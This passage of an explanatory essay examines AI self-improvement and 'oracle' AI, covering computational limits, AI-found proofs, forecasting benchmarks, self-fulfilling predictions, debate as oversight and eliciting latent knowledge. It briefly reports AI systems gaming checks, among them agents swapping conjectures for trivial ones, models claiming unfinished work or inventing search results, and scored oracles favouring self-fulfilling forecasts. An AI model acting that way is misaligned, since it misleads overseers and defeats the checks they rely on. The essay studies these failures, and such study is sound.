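Suppose the handover cuts the time AI software takes to double from twelve months to six. If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, the next doubling takes 5.2 months, the one after that takes less, and the explosion is under way. If λ is 0.8 instead, the next doubling takes 6.9 months, and progress is already slowing. The two cases differ by only about seven weeks over these first two doublings, so a measurement with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish them. They would be easier to tell apart after several more doublings, but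 the information would be less useful by then.

Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If both figures are right, AI's contribution grew quickly, but the ongoing handover could still explain that growth. At most, we can say that AI now speeds up AI research, that the effect has grown, and that nobody has yet seen it run out.

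A gradual handover could also end in something like a threshold. If machines do their share of the work instantly and people take as long as ever over the rest, research goes twice as fast when machines do half the work, ten times as fast when they do 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast when they do 99 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the speed, as going from nothing to half did. Once machines do all the work, human speed no longer limits research.

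Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic uses it to explain why its researchers don't speed up as much as its coding does, but the law also suggests that this limit could vanish suddenly once the work no longer needs people. That point would be the threshold, rather than a level of intelligence as Good supposed, and the machines might be no cleverer after reaching it. How sharp the change would be depends on who is right about computing, because experiments take time even when nobody has to approve them. If experiments take up a tenth of the time and can't be sped up, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

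Companies and governments would have a natural place to stop if self-improvement sped up at a sharp threshold, but they would be left arguing about where to slow down if it sped up gradually. Anthropic has begun to slow down without knowing which will happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is so much shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

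Amodei also announced an experiment that interferes with self-improvement more directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent if a new model arrives every six months, and would lengthen it by almost half if one arrived every month. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop most when it is fastest. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile, which gave him time to shut it down.

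## Could any machine answer every question?

Even if self-improvement does speed up and continues until some machine is about as intelligent as anything can be, people could still ask it questions it couldn't answer. Logic rules out some answers, others would take too much computing or need evidence nobody has, and a few questions may have no answer. An oracle that fails on riddles would still be worth having, but one that can't tell whether a drug works would be much less useful than Good hoped.

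### Riddles and programs

No machine, however intelligent, can truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will your next answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer wasn't no. If it answers no, it should have answered yes, because its answer was no. The question does have an answer, though, and a bystander who knows the machine well could give it. If the machine isn't limited to yes or no, it can also reply that it can't answer truthfully, as a sensible person would.

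A more serious version concerns computer programs. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and a program that could always tell which would be extremely useful. In 1936 Turing in effect proved that nobody can write one. A modern form of his proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program H that reads any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop.
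2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D runs for ever. If H reports that it would run for ever, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H reports that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program as H.

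This matters outside computing because many mathematical conjectures amount to a claim that some program never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so H would settle the conjecture by reporting whether that program stops.

The same proof limits what anyone can prove. Suppose a set of axioms led to no false conclusions and settled, for every program, whether it stops. A computer could then act as H by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled the question for a given program. H cannot exist, so any set of axioms that leads to no false conclusions must leave some programs unsettled. Kurt Gödel had proved a similar result in a different way in 1931.

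Turing's proof limits oracles less than it seems to, though. It rules out a single program that is right about every program, but it doesn't identify any program whose behaviour nobody could discover. For any finite list of programs, some machine gives all the right answers, if only because it has them stored, and people will only ask a finite number of questions. But they can't have a guarantee that the machine will always answer and always be right.

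Turing introduced the word "oracle" into this subject in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He imagined an oracle as some unspecified means of solving problems that no program can solve, and said only that it "cannot be a machine". He then showed that a computer able to consult such an oracle still couldn't answer some questions about computers of its own kind. Good's oracle is a machine, so it isn't an oracle in Turing's sense.

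### Too much to work out

Chess has a finite number of positions, so a computer could in principle work back from every checkmate and find the best move in each position. But there are more than 10^44 positions. A computer that processed a billion billion of them every second would need over 3 × 10^18 years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

Near-perfect chess is much easier than perfect chess. The best programs beat every human player, and as Genewein and colleagues point out, they search only a small part of the possible continuations, using learned judgement to choose which ones to examine. Even perfect play may not require examining every position. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, using about 10^14 calculations for a game with 5 × 10^20 positions. Chess may not allow such a large reduction, but nobody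 has proved that it doesn't.

The same caution applies to limits that sound stricter. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles of some kinds grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, but the ones people need to solve are often easier. Much of this belief also rests on unproved assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one, the exponential time hypothesis.

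### Evidence nobody has

Weather forecasters have a different problem, because small errors in their measurements grow. Suppose an error doubles every day. An error of a thousandth of a degree today then becomes about one degree in ten days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times better would therefore keep the forecast useful for only about ten days longer. A forecast for a particular afternoon a year from now would need measurements about 10^110 times better. An oracle could still use past records to give the odds of rain that afternoon.

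Some questions can't be answered because the evidence has vanished. Shakespeare presumably said something to his wife when he left Stratford for London, but nobody wrote it down, and a machine could only invent a plausible speech. It isn't always obvious, however, which evidence has gone. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 burned a library of scrolls in Herculaneum so badly that they crumble when anyone unrolls them, but since 2023 researchers have used scans and machine learning to read passages from them while they are still rolled up.

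In other cases the evidence doesn't exist yet. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company says the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, received the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A cleverer machine might have proposed a better drug or designed a trial that needed fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the drug affected patients' lungs.

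A very good simulation of the human body would remove the need to wait, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate complicated living things precisely enough over long periods. Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner, but this can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to reduce deaths. In a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on the placebo. A machine that knew everything the doctors knew might well have recommended the drugs too.

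### No fact to find

A machine might know every fact relevant to a question and still have no answer to give. Suppose a town has money for a library, a swimming pool or a park, and asks the oracle which one its people want most. A third of them prefer the library to the pool and the pool to the park. Another third prefer the pool, then the park, then the library, and the rest prefer the park, then the library, then the pool. Two thirds of the town therefore prefer the library to the pool, two thirds prefer the pool to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the library. Whichever option the oracle names, most people would rather have one of the others.

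The oracle could explain this or suggest ways for the town to choose, but the choice between those ways would depend on what the townspeople think is fair. Asking the machine to settle ethics has the same problem if moral questions have no answers apart from what somebody values. Many everyday questions mix facts and values. "Should I take the job?" is partly about salaries and partly about what the person cares about, which she may not have decided yet.

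### The ideal reasoner

Genewein and colleagues list most of these obstacles, though not the one about values, in a table of the limits on any superintelligence. They add the laws of physics and the time and energy needed to move matter. They also warn that we can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

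The warning is right, partly because many of the limits are far away. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, for example, but at room temperature that minimum is so small that one kilowatt-hour could erase about 10^27 bits. Other limits apply to tasks that people can avoid. A driver can't predict each gust of wind but keeps the car on the road by correcting the steering. Similarly, a doctor treating ageing might never need to predict what a patient's cells would do in thirty years, as long as she could keep examining them and adjusting the treatment.

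A theory called AIXI, due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives a more exact idea of how well any machine could reason. AIXI is an imaginary agent that receives observations and rewards and has to choose its actions. It works like this:

1. It treats every possible computer program that could produce its observations and rewards as a theory of the world.
2. It gives each theory a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program, much as Bengio's Scientist AI would.
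3. After each observation, it lowers the weight of theories that predicted something else.
4. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the long run, averaged over all the remaining theories.

People who only want answers need only the part of the machine that predicts. Suppose this predictor has received the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A 10-bit program prints "01" for ever, and a 20-bit program prints "01" three times and then only 1s. The first program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would assign a probability of about 99.9 per cent to the next digit being 0.

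Such a predictor would learn very quickly. If the world follows a 100-bit program with no element of chance, a machine that always predicts whatever most of the remaining weight favours will make at most 100 mistakes, however long it goes on predicting. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to false theories, which it can then discard. The true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 2^100 and is never discarded, so the total weight, which starts at no more than 1, can halve at most 100 times.

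Nobody can build AIXI, because its theories are programs and it must know what each one predicts. Some programs run forever without predicting anything, and Turing's proof means that no machine can identify them all. Engineers can approximate AIXI by trying only short programs and giving up on slow ones, and the results improve with more computing. But each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a more practical approximation of the same ideal, though they say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

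AIXI is the best possible reasoner only on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight, so a specialised machine can beat it in a particular world. It also starts with no data, so it would have to wait for the results of the rentosertib trial to learn whether the drug works. It doesn't determine what is worth wanting, so somebody has to supply its rewards. The original version's theories don't cover its own behaviour, because they include only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI.

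### What machines have proved

Real machines now look most like oracles in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for instance, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

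The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two other tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library.

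The last check is easy to overlook, but a valid proof is worthless if it proves the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

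More results followed within two weeks:

- On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. AI had thus proved a limit that applies to AI.
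- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether a certain kind of operation on infinite-dimensional space must always keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't.
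- In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and the Riemann proof doesn't yet help them much with that. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, the proof is like an ancient oracle's answer, reliable but obscure. Some AI proofs are easier to follow, such as the five-page one on invariant subspaces, which anyone with the right training can read.

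Examiners are running out of hard questions whose answers they know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has now made a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

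The same models do worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own staff to six of them, including the two it scores highest overall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Unlike a theorem, a colleague's request seldom comes with an exact statement and a way to check the answer, so a machine's success at proofs is a poor guide to how well it will answer a question about next year's budget.

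### Predicting events

Forecasting is closer to what politicians would ask an oracle to do. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

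Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally forecast and update better in teams. The two market questions Good Judgment quotes, including whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from sports or climate records, unlike the novel events its clients ask about. Some AI systems may also be copying the markets. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

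A competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because its professionals make new ones each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the best AI systems, as a team, against a team of professionals. Zero would be a draw, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
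| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce one at least as large about 94 per cent of the time. The four best individual forecasters were still people. In August, De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thought AI was close to human performance, which he had not thought a year earlier. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his view.

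Machines can match people at predicting the future without predicting it well. Professionals and machines might have drawn level because the rest is luck that nobody can predict, or because both lack the same information. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so they leave open how much better a superintelligence could do.

Governments would also ask the oracle what will happen *if* they do something. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters.

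Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when inflation is already high. A forecaster who only knows what usually goes together would predict high inflation after a rise in rates, and a careless minister might conclude that the rise had caused it. To work out what a rise in rates would do, the machine has to compare cases that are alike in everything except the interest rate. Alexander points out that an AI could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors. But people can never observe what would have happened under the other policy, so they can't easily check the answer. The institute is using the computer strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

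Forecasters of both kinds have been poor at predicting progress in AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI solved one in September. An oracle with the same weakness would be poor at predicting what its own successors could do.

### New ideas

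All these machines learned from human writing, and perhaps they can only rearrange human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without somebody who has experiences and can connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, a model could become superhuman in speed and memory but still have only the concepts it was given.

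Genewein and colleagues ask us to imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only what people knew before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But no person alive in 1650 could have done it either. Reaching the theory took many people more than 250 years, with better telescopes and a great many experiments. The example compares one machine with a whole civilisation, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a large group of machines might get past this barrier even if no single one could.

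Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most of the necessary ideas and evidence existed by 1911. Einstein had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed box, mathematicians had studied curved spaces for over fifty years, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was drifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Nobody had yet combined these into a theory in which matter curves space and time.

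A pass would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided that no later text had slipped into the training data. A failure would show less, because people had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from. The test also gives the machine some help that Einstein didn't have, since asking for a new theory of gravity implies that the old one needs replacing.

The recent proofs are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he steered the search from a simpler problem to one that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made an important suggestion towards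 the end. That sounds more like a new connection than a new kind of mathematics, but Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet. A good sign of a new concept would be mathematicians still using it for other purposes in ten years.

Mathematics can't settle the rest of Lerchner's argument, because a mathematician doesn't have to get her concepts from measurements. The editor who added a doubt to the end of Good's 1962 essay was also thinking of experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. Cameras, microphones and other sensors have since translated a good deal of experience, so the doubt is weaker than it was. But much of what scientists know is never written down or recorded by a sensor. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published descriptions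 alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. A machine that had read every paper on the laser but had never watched anyone build one would have been in the same position as the laboratories that failed.

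## Is a machine that only answers safe?

An oracle with gaps in its knowledge would still be useful for questions about drugs, banks and wars. The cautious proposal is to build one that only answers questions and to leave all action to people. This protects people only if the answers themselves do no harm, someone can tell good answers from bad ones, and the machine's owners continue to use it only for answering questions.

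### A forecast that ruins a bank

A forecast can change the outcome it describes because people read it and act on it. If the outcome then matches the forecast, the forecast is a *self-fulfilling prediction*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank run as an example. A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if they all try to withdraw it at once, and a forecast that the bank will fail can help cause them to do so.

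Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is 30 per cent or less, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 10 per cent. If it is 60 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99 per cent. In between, the real chance rises in a straight line.

The oracle's makers want honest probabilities, so they score it with a rule that normally makes honesty pay. One such rule, which Good proposed in 1952, sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 10 per cent earns a penalty of 0.11 if the bank survives and 2.30 if it fails. If the real chance is also 10 per cent, the penalty averages 0.33. Other forecasts give these results:

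| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 40% | about 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 99% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Only three forecasts of the bank's chance of failure prove accurate: 10 per cent, about 40 per cent and 99 per cent. All three are honest, but the scoring penalty is by far the smallest for 99 per cent, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a likely survival. A machine that chooses its answers to get the best score will therefore publish the 99 per cent forecast, which ruins the bank.

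The machine does best by bringing about whichever outcome it can make most certain, which need not be the bank's failure. If calm depositors cut the real chance of failure to 0.5 per cent, a forecast of 0.5 per cent would have an average penalty of 0.03, and the machine would do best by reassuring everybody.

A machine may even get the lowest penalty by giving a false answer. Suppose another bank's chance of failing is 15 per cent plus half of whatever the forecast is. The only accurate forecast is 30 per cent. This time the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. A forecast of 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21. A forecast of zero lowers the real chance to 15 per cent and has an average penalty of 0.15, so the machine does better by saying that the bank can't fail.

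Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts will lead to inaccurate ones in some cases where the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, if the makers know a limit on that influence, they can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as they like. They can't always do so when there are three or more possible outcomes. In simulations of simple invented worlds, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

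Many scientific questions don't have this problem, since whether a molecule sticks to a protein doesn't depend on what the oracle publishes. But *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that predictions affect outcomes whenever they concern people. Most questions a government would like to ask do concern people, such as whether a currency will collapse or a neighbouring country will attack.

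### Taking away the incentive

Engineers can train a machine to match each outcome as it happened, without rewarding it for having changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to an honest forecast, but which one depends on where the machine starts. If its early forecasts for the first bank are below about 40 per cent, they will move to 10 per cent, and if they are above it, they will move to 99. The machine may therefore ruin the bank even though its training doesn't favour that outcome.

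Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the machine only on answers that nobody reads. Most of the time, people read the answer and the machine gets no score. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why this should work. The machine can't raise its score by using its answer to influence the world, because any answer that people read goes unscored. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

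This removes the reason to manipulate people, but it has drawbacks. The machine learns only from the hidden answers, so if the system hides one in a hundred, the machine needs a million questions to learn from 10,000 answers. The questions must also be ones that an automatic system can score later. To learn whether a treatment works, people would have to test it even when they never saw the machine's advice about it. When an answer is hidden, they must also not ask a second machine the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

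A more serious problem is that an answer may become wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company might make a profit of 6. If people did read it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned to predict 6, so the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for making it.

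The same thing can happen to the bank. If rumours have already raised its chance of failing to 60 per cent, the machine will correctly report that figure as the chance without a forecast. When the newspaper prints it, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Heitzig objects to the whole approach because the answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone who reads it knows that assumption is false.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that separate code, which people can inspect, should choose among the forecasts that would come true, using written rules such as preferring the least harmful one. This works well for the bank, because a forecast of 10 per cent is both accurate and good for the depositors. An election is harder, because if forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent for the governing party would both come true, whoever writes the rule chooses the government.

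Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values instead of a single number. Suppose the bank would have a 42 per cent chance of failing if the newspaper printed nothing. Printing "42 per cent" would raise the chance to 46, printing "46" would raise it to 56, and the next steps are 88 and 99, where it stops. The oracle reports the whole range from start to stop, "42 to 99 per cent". Heitzig proves that this rule gives an answer that stays true after people have read it, provided that a higher forecast never makes failure less likely and that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than every number in it would on its own.

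The rule leaves the machine nothing to choose, but under the same conditions, publishing "42 to 99 per cent" still leaves at least a 46 per cent chance that the bank fails. The answer also depends heavily on the starting point. If the chance without a forecast were 38 per cent instead of 42, the steps would lead down to 10, and the newspaper would print "10 to 38 per cent". A small mistake in estimating the chance without a forecast, a situation that never arises, could therefore turn a reassuring answer into an alarming one. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-fulfilling value. For this bank it gives "10 to 99 per cent", which is true but too wide to be of much use to a depositor.

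People can sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of Covid cases that no published number can get right. If the forecast is high, the government orders people to keep apart and there are few cases. If it is low, the government does nothing and there are many. But an oracle can correctly forecast many cases without the order and few with it, and both forecasts stay true after publication. This works when the forecast affects the outcome through one identifiable decision. It is much harder when the outcome depends on the decisions of thousands of depositors. AI systems have also so far been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

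An answer may help the wrong reader even if making it public changes nothing else. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) imagine a defender and an attacker who each search one of two places for treasure, and who split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each expects to get half on average. If an oracle tells only the defender where to look, she expects three quarters, but if it tells both, each expects half again. They also prove that, in a large class of contests, public advice good enough to always give the defender her best strategy lets an attacker with enough computing power work out his own. The oracle can avoid this by identifying who is asking, or sometimes by revealing only part of its information. Two people's interests are seldom so completely opposed in real life, but those of a bank's security staff and people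 trying to rob it are fairly close to that.

### Proofs and plans

Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because the computer check would have given the same result whatever Claude's motives were. An oracle that only proved theorems that people had stated exactly would be about as safe as an oracle can be.

Suppose a finance minister asks how to reform pensions without causing a crisis, and receives a 400-page plan. Her staff can check the arithmetic and look up the laws. But they can't try both the plan and its alternatives to see which works better, and the results may take thirty years to appear. A computer can find the invalid step in a faulty proof, but a plan can be bad because it omits a crucial fact, even if every statement in it is true.

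A second machine could look for what is missing. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Suppose one system defends an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent points to the half that contains the mistake, then to the quarter that contains it, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

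Debate fails if neither the judge nor the opponent can find the false step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one side can easily produce a dishonest argument that the other can't easily refute. A method from 2025 avoids it for problems that divide into parts in a sufficiently stable way, and the 2026 paper adds a method with worst-case guarantees. These results assume ideal debaters and exact rules, so they don't show how well a tired official would judge.

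Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The first figure is low because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The second is only slightly better than chance. Weighted votes among several judges were more accurate, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

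In another part of the study, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, so the adviser didn't help. This matters because Good and nearly everyone since have imagined a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as these judges, and that many of the judges' mistakes in earlier experiments came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to real advisers, since an honest oracle wouldn't argue for the wrong answer half the time, but people who don't know whether their oracle is honest have the most need to check it.

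Debate didn't reliably help when weaker AI models replaced the human judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though the fall may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the best chance, but in all four the overseer succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

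Engineers can also use debate during training, so that a model learns not to give answers whose flaws a critic would expose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this made models less likely to earn good scores in ways their makers didn't intend. The problems had definite final answers, however, and the paper warns that results may differ for questions of value or answers that people find hard to evaluate. The critic also learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers limited the length of its critiques. The limits they tested, of up to 150 words, leave little room to explain a subtle flaw in a pension plan.

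Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may come away with the wrong impression. More patients will agree to an operation if the surgeon says that nine in ten people survive it than if the surgeon says that one in ten dies, though both statements give the same information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, which could choose among true statements for their effect on the reader and still pass a check of each statement.

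### Getting a model to report what it knows

People would have less to check if they could be sure that a model reports what it knows. Researchers call the problem of getting it to do so *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose engineers train an AI system to inspect bridges, and score it on bridges whose condition they know. A system that reports the real condition of each bridge gets a perfect score, but so does one that reports whatever the engineers would believe. The two give different answers only when the engineers are wrong, which is when they need the system. Those cases can't affect the score because nobody has noticed the mistake.

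Current models sometimes report things they have reason to know are false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, mention two cases from 2025. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't done, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify.

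To study such behaviour without teaching a model to lie, researchers used Chinese models whose makers had trained them to censor certain subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned the facts. The researchers put 90 such questions to two of these models. Some methods, including further training on honesty in unrelated matters, made the answers more truthful. The best methods also worked on larger models, but none removed all the false answers.

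The most encouraging result is that the censored models, when asked whether something they had written was false, did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This suggests that training can change what a model tells people without making it unable to recognise the truth. However, these models had no apparent reason to protect their false answers from a follow-up question, and a misaligned oracle might have one. The researchers could also measure their success against facts that another model had supplied, but nobody will have such facts for a machine that knows more than everyone else.

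Bengio's group hopes to reduce the problem by making its Scientist AI give its reasons as sentences, each with its own probability. A bad explanation would then tend to contradict some of the machine's other estimates. The group admits this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could encode beliefs that never appear in its sentences.

### From tools to agents

Even if engineers build an honest answer-only system whose answers people can check, its owners may not keep it answer-only. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that systems that only inform people will lose to systems that act, for two reasons.

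The first reason people may let an oracle act on its own is economic. A person who has to approve each action slows the whole system, so a trading firm that lets its programs act alone will reach deals before one that doesn't. As the program improves, the person also has less to contribute and becomes worse at noticing mistakes. Customers also usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it.

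Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A learner that can choose what to look at needs far less data than one that can't. Suppose a metal part breaks above some unknown temperature, and there are 1,024 possible limits. An engineer who chooses each test based on the last result can find the limit in ten tests by halving the range each time. If she picked temperatures at random, she would typically need more than a thousand. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

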